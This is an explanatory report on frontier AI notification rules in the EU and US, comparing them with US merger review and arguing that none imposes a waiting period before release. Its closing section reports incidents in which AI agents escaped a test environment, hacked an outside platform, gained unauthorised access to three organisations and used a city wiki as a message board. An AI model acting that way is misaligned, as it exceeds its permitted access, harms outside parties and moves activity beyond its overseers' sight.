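# Frontier AI notification duties and why none imposes a waiting period

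## What a waiting period is and what a notice alone does

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2023, the European Union, the US federal government and several US states have written rules that require the developer of such a model to give an authority or the public information about it, such as how much computation its training took or what the developer's own safety tests found. A notification duty is a legal duty to give an authority specified information about a model, whatever the authority then does with it. A waiting period is a fixed time after the notice during which the developer may not lawfully release the model, meaning make it available outside the company.

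No binding notification duty in the EU or the US requires developers to wait before releasing a frontier model. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the Act's threshold or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the consolidated text of July 2026, does not require the developer to delay release in the meantime. Illinois, the third state to pass a frontier AI law after California and New York, will require a report on each new model from 2028. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives the deadline as "before or concurrent with" deployment, so a developer can file on launch day. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for reports but no waiting period, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Tam's *United States*, a survey of American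 frontier AI rules, mentions several bipartisan bills that would add evaluations before deployment or other mandatory safeguards, but none has become law yet.

The claim covers only binding notification duties. Some developers voluntarily let government testers examine their models, and in June 2026 the US government forced the developer Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The claim excludes both cases because neither rests on a duty to notify. It also excludes China, whose rules require a filing before public launch.

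A notice can be useful even without a waiting period. The US Commerce Department described some of the uses in the Federal Register (2024), when it proposed a reporting rule under the 2023 order. Companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. Officials would have used the reports to judge whether the government needed to act, for example to keep foreign adversaries from stealing a model. In the EU, a notice leads to the model being added to a public list of models with systemic risk, the Act's upper tier, where heavier duties apply. The authority learns that the model exists and can use any other powers it has, but the notice does not delay the developer's planned launch.

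### What the regulator's silence means

Suppose a developer sends in its notice and hears nothing back. If the law requires only notice, the silence has no legal effect, because the developer never needed an answer. The silence also has no effect under a waiting period that gives the authority no power to object. The developer still has to wait out the period before release, which gives the authority time to prepare, perhaps by warning the operators of power grids or hospitals.

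An objection window is a waiting period in which the regulator may stop the release or attach conditions to it. If the regulator doesn't respond by the deadline, the release may go ahead. Under an approval regime, by contrast, release is unlawful until the regulator approves it, however long that takes. American drug regulation works this way, and Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the US debate of 2026 extended to a mandatory regime in the style of the Food and Drug Administration.

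An objection window and an approval regime differ most when the regulator is slow. If an understaffed office doesn't review a model in time, an objection window lets the model through unexamined, whereas an approval regime holds it back even if it is harmless. Much of the disagreement over waiting periods comes from differences in which of these errors people fear more.

Labels are a poor guide to which kind of rule a proposal contains. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would create an objection window, although his call for mandatory government reviews before deployment sounds like an approval regime. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30 more, and release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. The bill is an objection window because the developer could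 go ahead if the government missed its deadline, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. If Congress enacted it, it would no longer be true that no binding US duty makes developers wait before release.

### The five parts of a notify-and-wait rule

A rule that makes a company notify and then wait has five parts: a trigger that determines who must file, the information they must file, a waiting period, a power to object, and a default outcome when the period ends. US merger review has all five. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger or acquisition to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice before they close the deal. The Global Legal Post's *Merger Control Law Guide* (2026) describes the filing as "mandatory and suspensory"; "suspensory" means that the companies cannot close the deal during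 the waiting period.

The trigger is size. Under the statute, in title 15 of the U.S. Code, the duty applies when the buyer would end up holding more than $200 million of the target's shares and assets. It also applies between $50 million and $200 million if the companies themselves are large enough. (These are base figures, which move each year with gross national product.)

The statute directs the Federal Trade Commission to require the companies to file the documents the agencies need to judge whether the deal may violate the antitrust laws. For most deals, the buyer and seller both submit data about their industry and their own businesses.

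The waiting period starts when the agencies receive the completed forms and runs for 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer. The agencies can end it early if the deal raises no concerns. They can also extend it by sending a "second request" for more documents before it expires. The companies then may not close the deal until they have substantially complied and a further period, typically 30 days, has passed. Because that further period begins only after the companies comply, the total wait can last for months. To delay the deal any longer, the agencies need either the companies' agreement or a federal court order. An incomplete filing can also lengthen the wait. *During the Initial Waiting Period*, a text on merger practice, describes several cases in which officials reviewing second-request material discovered that a company had left required documents out of its first filing, and treated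 the original waiting period as never having begun.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to go to court to block a deal. At the end of its review, it can close the investigation, settle on terms that restore competition, or ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction that stops the deal while a trial goes on. Often it doesn't need an injunction, because companies sometimes abandon a deal once they learn that a challenge is likely.

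If the period expires and no court has intervened, the parties may close. The Act therefore creates an objection window, though unusually a judge rather than the regulator makes the final decision on an objection. If the agencies don't object, the deal can proceed, but the statute preserves their right to sue later, whatever they did or didn't do during the wait. The statute's text sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000 a day for companies that close too early.

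That later right to sue is more useful for mergers than it would be for some AI models. A court can order a company to sell a business it should not have bought, but it cannot recall model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once people have downloaded them. A model that users reach only through the developer's servers is easier to withdraw, but withdrawing it would not undo any harm already done.

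The AI duties in force in the EU and the US have a trigger and a list of required information, but no period during which the developer must wait. A power to object would not by itself create one. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of, for example, more than $1 billion in damages. CNA's report on the draft mentions no period during which a developer must hold a model back. Without one, a company could release a model before a judge considered whether to suspend it.

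### Training compute and compute thresholds

Most of these laws identify frontier models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. Training a model means running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, often many billions of numbers, to improve its outputs. Each adjustment takes a vast number of additions and multiplications, nearly all on numbers with a decimal point. One such addition or multiplication is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations, however long training takes.

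*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. One chip running at full speed for a week (604,800 seconds) performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Performing 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice, because chips do not reach their rated speed in real training runs.

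A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The 2023 US order set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and California and Illinois use the same figure. California's law, SB 53, covers any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to Mondaq's *California Moves To Regulate Frontier AI With A Focus On Catastrophic Risk*, and places additional duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

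Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter on practical grounds, though lawmakers would presumably prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers have measured and call scaling laws. Compute is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small firms. Most important for a notification duty, a developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is not yet a model whose capabilities can be tested.

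Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and one of its serious faults is that it is unclear what to count. The preamble to the EU Act includes the fine-tuning that follows the main training run, while Heim and Koessler would leave it out. They estimate that fine-tuning takes around 1% of the main run's compute in most cases, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. An extra 14% would put a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP over the EU threshold.

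A deeper fault is that capability no longer comes from training alone. A model can do better on hard tasks by reasoning for longer or making many attempts at an answer, both of which use compute after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough of this later compute, which he finds that the EU threshold and the revoked American one both exclude. His figures are illustrative, not measured, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall below both thresholds.

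A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. That is a modest number of notices to register, but it would be a heavy load for an office that had to examine each model within 30 days.

Compute is therefore a much better basis for triggering a notify-and-wait rule than for deciding whether to object. Heim and Koessler would use it to identify models that deserve scrutiny, then choose safeguards through closer evaluation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute thresholds. A regulator that stopped a release because the model was large would have a weak case in court.

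### One model on a calendar

The duties apply at different points in a model's life, and a hypothetical example makes them easier to compare. In this example, a large company trains a model at a steady pace using a total of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and every date falls in the same year.

| Date | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Planning | The developer settles the design and reserves the chips |
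| 1 March | Training | The main training run begins |
| 7 March | Training | The run passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 May | Training | The run passes 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 July | Internal deployment | Training ends and the company's own staff start to use the model |
| 1 August | Access for trusted partners | A few chosen outside organisations get the model |
| 1 September | Release | The model goes on general offer |

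Planning matters because a developer knows by then roughly how large the training run will be. Large runs require "the upfront allocation of compute resources", according to the Commission's guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Internal deployment matters because a wait tied to release does not cover the two months in which staff already use the model. Access for trusted partners falls between the two, since some people outside the company can use the model but the public cannot. A statute with a waiting period would have to specify whether this step counts as release.

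A developer may keep changing a model after 1 September, for example by training it further in November. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that EU guidelines treat the result as the same model, whereas the Illinois law requires a new report on any substantially modified model. A waiting period based on the Illinois rule would therefore restart with each large update, unlike one based on the EU guidelines.

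If this calendar included a 30-day objection window, with a clock that followed the merger rules, a developer planning to release on 1 September would have to file a complete notice by 1 August. If the regulator asked for more information on 20 August and the developer answered on 30 September, a further 30 days would delay the launch to 30 October, two months later than planned. Filing earlier would avoid the delay, but how early a developer can file depends on what the notice has to contain. A notice that states only the planned compute could be filed on 1 February, but its 30 days would end in early March, when there is no finished model to test and so hardly anything to object to. A notice that must include test results on the finished model could not be filed before July.

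## The 2023 US executive order and its compute reports

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for developers to submit reports from the planning of a training run until the work ended. Until President Trump revoked it, the order entitled the government to learn about a model months before release but gave it no power to delay that release.

### Who had to report, and what

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them (Federal Register, 2023). The same deadline applied to requiring reports from any company, person or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster.

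The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a full copy of the order, lists the definition's examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards against such uses did not take a model outside the definition.

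Biden also told the Secretary to set technical thresholds. Until the Secretary did so, these figures applied:

- for most models, more than 10^26 operations of training compute;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations;
- for computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

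A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Building one would take about 320,000 A100 chips. The cluster threshold therefore covered anyone whose hardware could train a reportable model in about two weeks, whatever they intended to use it for.

The 10^26 threshold was high for its time. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly 318 times fewer, according to *The AI Executive Order*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The briefing also cites a Biden administration official as saying that the threshold would probably exclude existing models and cover the next generation.

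Model developers had to report their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and possessed the model's weights, how they kept those weights secure, and the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.

The red-team results were meant to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards body. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any tests they had run of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. On its face, this wording did not require companies to run any tests, only to disclose those they had run.

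In its opening principles, the order endorsed testing AI systems "before they are put to use", but Section 4.2 did not make release depend on the results.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which surveys American industry for defence purposes, was responsible for collecting the reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It then proposed replacing this one-off survey with a standing duty to report. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024, and the public had until 11 October to comment.

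The proposal would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to individuals. They would have had to notify the Bureau by email if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planning to do either within six months. Notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. A notice filed on 15 April would have had to cover plans up to 15 October.

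After receiving the company's email, the Bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. The questions would have to cover the subjects in the order, but the Bureau could add others. If the Bureau found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. If the Bureau wanted an answer clarified, the company would have seven days, though it could ask for more time. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

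The Bureau also raised the network speed in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and left biological models to a separate survey. It specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, since a company that counted it as one would halve its total. It included fine-tuning in its definition of training but did not make clear whether a company had to add fine-tuning to the main run when checking a model against the threshold.

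The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for filing, and that new respondents would have spent a total of 5,000 hours a year complying. If all 15 had filed, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The proposal relied on the existing survey regulations for penalties. Under the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Bureau can subpoena a company that fails to respond, and the government can then ask a federal court to compel an answer. Anyone who wilfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would have meant little to a company that could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, though the risk of prison might have been a stronger deterrent.

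### The example model under the proposed rule

The example model in the previous section took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, so the proposed rule would have covered it. The table below assumes that the Bureau sends its questions a week after each notice, though the proposal set no deadline for sending them.

| Date | State of the model | Step under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | The developer has not settled the design | The company files a notice if it already plans the run |
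| 15 April | Training is six weeks old | The company files a notice of the run |
| 22 April | Training continues | The Bureau sends questions |
| 22 May | The run has passed 10^26 operations | The company's answers are due |
| 15 July | Staff are using the finished model | The company files a notice covering the quarter in which it trained the model |
| 22 July | Internal deployment continues | The Bureau sends new questions |
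| 21 August | Trusted partners have access | The company's answers are due, including red-team results |
| 1 September | Release | None |

The Bureau would have known about the model by 15 April at the latest, 139 days before release. If the company had formed its plan by mid-January, the Bureau would have known more than seven months before release, before training began. Either notice would have left time for a 30-day objection window, or one several times as long.

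Useful evidence would have arrived much later. The answers due in May would have covered a half-trained model, and red-team results for the finished model might not have reached the Bureau until 21 August, 11 days before release. If the Bureau had taken until 3 August to send its second set of questions, the answers would not have been due until after the release.

Because the proposal set its quarterly deadlines by fixed calendar dates, a company could also have released a model before it had to file a notice. A company that decided on 20 April to train a model, finished in June and released it on 1 July would not have had to file anything until 15 July. This speed would be unusual for a run of this size, which needs chips reserved in advance.

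Suppose the August answers had shown that the model was very good at attacking power grids. The Bureau could have asked more questions or alerted other officials. It could not freely have warned the companies that run the grids, because the survey regulations treat all responses as confidential. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security could have disclosed them only after determining that keeping them secret was contrary to the interest of national defence. The developer could still have released the model on 1 September as planned.

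### Why the reports could not hold back a release

As Morrison Foerster explains, a president can impose a duty on private companies by executive order only if the Constitution or a law passed by Congress gives him the power to do so. To require the reports, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that helps the government ensure that American industry can supply what national defence requires.

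The relevant power is in section 705 of the Act, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code. It allows the president to demand information and reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, as far as he considers this necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. In 2003, Congress added that he may use it to study whether American industry can support national defence. These powers are considerable, but they are all for gathering information, and none allows the president to forbid a company to sell or publish a product.

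The Act's enforcement provisions don't create a waiting period either. A court can issue an injunction against violations of the Act, so it could have ordered a developer to answer the Bureau's questions. But releasing a model did not violate the Act, even if the developer hadn't answered. The Bureau could perhaps have set a reporting deadline before each release, but if a developer missed it, only the failure to report would have been illegal, not the release.

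Congress has sometimes chosen to give presidents the power to block private activity. For example, a 1988 amendment to the Defense Production Act lets the president stop foreign investments that threaten national security, as Mehra (2025) recounts in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Another part of section 4.2 rested on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. There Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. The providers would also have had to bar foreign resellers from selling their services unless the resellers filed similar reports. A reseller that didn't report would therefore have been banned from reselling cloud services, but the ban would not have covered releasing a model.

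The purpose of the Defense Production Act also made it an awkward basis for delay. In the Federal Register, the Bureau justified its proposal partly by the need to ensure that dual-use models were available to defence manufacturers. It wanted to know how many companies were building them, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military equipment, and whether adversaries might misuse them. Inside Government Contracts, a legal blog, read the proposal as a sign that the government was keen to buy such models and might help fill gaps in what industry could offer.

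Neither the order nor the proposal included a waiting period, and Biden's officials could not have created one under the statutory power they chose. But none of this shows that they wanted one and gave it up for lack of authority.

### Whether the Act covered even the reports

Some critics argued that Biden had exceeded his authority merely by demanding information. Mehra concedes that the wording of section 705 is broad. But she argues that the president may use it only to administer the Act, and that the Act exists to secure critical goods for national defence. AI was not in short supply. By her figures, the market brought in more than $214 billion in the year after the order. She thinks the reports were better suited to designing future regulation than to protecting supply.

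Mehra's case draws on a federal appeals court decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, which required a clear connection between a president's order and the purposes of the law it relies on. She also suggests that courts might apply the "major questions" doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress has handed over a power of great economic or political significance. She acknowledges that courts have traditionally used the doctrine against agency regulations, not executive orders. She does not object to every order of this kind, and expects that courts would defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries.

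Bullock (2024) makes the opposing case in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, published by the Institute for Law & AI. He agrees that indefinite reporting would have been new, because the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries, including one of AI in 1994. But he finds nothing in the Act that requires a survey to end. Congress has also widened the definition of national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis.

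Bullock treats these uses of the Act as precedents, but others have objected to such uses. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data from companies would intrude on the people who owned and worked in them. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider idea of national defence.

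On the text of the law, Bullock has the better argument. Mehra's examples of goals unrelated to defence, such as labelling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination, come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2 has its own stated aims, including national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure, and the Bureau tied the reports to military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity in its proposal. Mehra's objection would have been stronger if the Bureau, which was free to add questions, had asked about subjects with no such connection.

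However, Bullock's defence does not support a waiting period, because it relies on the breadth of a power to obtain information. If critics could plausibly argue that a questionnaire stretched the Act, a court would very probably have struck down a ban on release under the same section.

### What became of the duty

The AI companies did not object to mandatory reports in principle. In its public comment, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four, more time to answer questions, and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted the Bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and use it only for limited purposes. The libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation did object, arguing that the Act was meant for emergencies. Bullock concluded from the comments that a lawsuit was unlikely, since the companies with the clearest right to sue seemed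 content. He expected the Bureau to adopt an amended version of the rule soon, unless the next administration changed course.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in an order reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, he told officials to review everything the government had done under Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security appears never to have issued a final rule. Its proposal would have added a section 702.7 to the survey regulations, but the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still ends that part at section 702.6. The only reports the Bureau is known to have required under Order 14110 are therefore those from the January 2024 survey. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced models relies on voluntary oversight, according to the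 Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The survey power has outlived the order. The Defense Production Act is a temporary law that Congress must keep renewing, and an extension passed in December 2025 ran to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Trump was still using the Act after that extension's end date, invoking part of it on 22 October to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Even if Congress let the Act lapse, the power to demand information would last another two years under section 705. A president could therefore probably require AI developers to report again without a new law, but would need one to attach a waiting period to those reports.

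## The EU duty to notify the Commission

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models that pose systemic risk and, unlike Biden's order, gives the recipient of the notice some power to restrict the model. Article 51 defines which models pose systemic risk, and Article 52 sets out when their developers must notify the Commission. Both articles have applied since August 2025, although the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

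### Which models Article 51 covers

A general-purpose model belongs in the Act's upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models so far. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's 2025 Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, puts the cost of a training run that size at tens of millions of euros. The threshold is 100 times the 10^23 FLOP figure in the Commission's guidelines on what counts as a general-purpose model, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

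The Commission can also place a less capable model in the upper tier if its impact is equivalent, for example because it has a great many users or access to powerful tools. The developer of such a model doesn't have to notify anyone, because the duty covers only models that meet the high-impact condition, which in practice mostly means those above the compute threshold. The Commission can change that threshold, or add others, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the Act.

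### When the notice is due

A developer must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second possibility moves the duty forward to the planning stage. *Recital 112*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant part of the Act's preamble, explains that developers reserve computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

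The developer in the example reserves its chips on 1 February for a run twenty times the EU threshold, so it can hardly claim to be unsure whether the model will cross it. Its notice is due by 15 February, two weeks before training starts and 198 days before the planned release on 1 September. If it had not known until the run passed 10^25 FLOP on 7 March, its notice would have been due by 21 March, 164 days before release. A 30-day objection window would fit easily into either interval.

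The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For a model above the threshold, this could be little more than a calculation of its training compute. Unlike Biden's order, Article 52 does not require red-team results or a description of safeguards. It also does not require a release date.

According to the recital, the notice helps the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, anticipate models being placed on the market, and lets developers start talking to it early. The recital treats the notice as especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to apply after release. Article 52 imposes no waiting period, though the same concern could have supported one for open models.

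The duty is less certain for a company that trains a large model with no plans to sell it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The European Commission nevertheless treats notification as one of several duties that apply during development if the developer intends to put the model on the market. A company could therefore argue that it owes no notice until it forms that intention.

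Keeping the model in-house may not avoid the duty for long, however. Under the Commission's reading of another recital, a developer that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover systemic-risk models. If the example developer's staff in Europe start using the model through an in-house system on 1 July, the company may already have placed it on the market two months before what it regards as the release, though this point appears untested.

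### What the Commission decides

A developer can argue in its notice that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The arguments must concern the model's specific characteristics, and the Commission rejects them if they are not "sufficiently substantiated". Because the arguments accompany the notice, they may be due before there is a model to test. On 15 February, the developer in the example could describe its model's design and training data, but it could not yet show the limits of the finished model's capabilities.

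Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer these arguments, and it does not suspend release while the Commission considers them. The answer affects only the model's classification. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the developer avoids the heavier duties of the upper tier. If it rejects them, those duties apply, but the developer can still release the model.

If a developer sends no notice, the Commission can still designate the model after learning about it. It can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. An alert must give reasons and have the support of a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

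The developer of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and only with new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. On the article's wording, this route is open only to models that the Commission has designated, with no mention of models that crossed the compute threshold and whose developers failed to persuade the Commission not to classify them.

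A developer that fails to notify the Commission breaches the Act and risks a fine. But Article 52 does not make the release itself unlawful, whereas US merger law bars companies from closing a large deal without filing.

### The duties that follow from classification

Articles 53 and 54 apply to general-purpose models in both tiers. Under Article 53, developers must document how they trained and tested a model and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. They must also give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they place a model on the market.

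Under Article 55, developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and the hardware they run on from attack. The systemic risks include those that arise from developing a model, so developers must do some of this work before release. They do it themselves and do not need the AI Office to approve the result.

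Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters on 1 December 2026 that under these duties developers may not go on developing, marketing or using a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026). On her account, EU law already forbids some releases. But the developer is the first to judge whether its own model's risk is acceptable, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

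The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers systemic-risk models. It requires signatories to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before placing such a model on the market. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report covers the model's characteristics and how the developer assessed and reduced its systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that signatories must carry out the underlying risk process before major deployment decisions, including significant updates to a model already on the market.

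The Model Report is the closest thing the AI Office receives to what a regulator would need during a waiting period, because it contains an analysis of the model and not just a compute figure. But a company could meet a deadline of "before market placement" by sending the report the day before launch, which would leave the AI Office almost no time to read it.

The deadline may also fall earlier than the developer expects. The Act defines placing on the market as the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. If one of the example developer's trusted partners is a European company that receives the model on 1 August as part of a business relationship, the model is probably placed on the market that day. The Model Report would then be due before 1 August, rather than before the public launch a month later.

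Signing the Code is voluntary, so the Model Report is not a legal duty in its own right. Developers that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way, which the Commission says may include reporting to the AI Office. Signing can benefit a developer because the AI Office may take it into account in its supervision, and the Commission may do so when it sets a fine.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, whereas the Act requires only that developers report them "without undue delay". According to the law firm BCLP, the deadlines are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

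### Powers to question, test and restrict

The Commission can use its powers over general-purpose models whether or not it has received a notice. These powers range from requesting information to removing a model from the market.

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documentation and other information | The Commission needs it to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | Information already gathered is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risk |
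| 93 | Request compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

A developer has to reply to a request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer.

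Evaluations are more intrusive. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office examine a model after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API (a software interface for using it remotely) or to its source code. A regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 covers the technical means of access, the choice of experts and the procedure for fines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

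The European Commission's *Article 93* contains the strongest measures. The Commission can ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the article does not expressly require an evaluation before these measures. Although these are requests, a developer that ignores one risks a fine. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter, much as American merger agencies settle a case.

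Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

It is unclear whether the Commission can use all these powers before a model is on the market. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 neither provides for this nor rules it out. A model can be withdrawn or recalled only after release, but restricting its availability might, on a generous reading, include stopping a launch.

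Suppose the generous reading is right, and the AI Office starts asking questions as soon as it receives the example developer's notice on 15 February. It would have more than six months to request documents, evaluate the model once training ended and ask the Commission to restrict it. If it had not finished by 1 September, the release would go ahead, as it would at the end of an objection window. But the developer would not have to wait that long, and could move the release forward to July without breaking any rule on timing, provided it had met its other duties.

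### Enforcement from August to December 2026

Until August 2026, the AI Office had to rely on cooperation. Virkkunen had said that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory then, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe.

The first formal requests went out within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, and 29 August was a Saturday. He adds that each request was headed "Simple request for information" and that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The heading is misleading because Article 91 obliges model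 developers to reply. Mondaq explains that companies may leave a "simple" request unanswered under the Act's separate rules for AI systems.

According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said in October that the Commission had sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 companies. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring models after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside experts should test a model.

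These questions were about general practice, but the AI Office soon had specific incidents to ask about. During the summer, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a further case, in which OpenAI's agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it, but Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known of the case for weeks before the company publicly acknowledged it.

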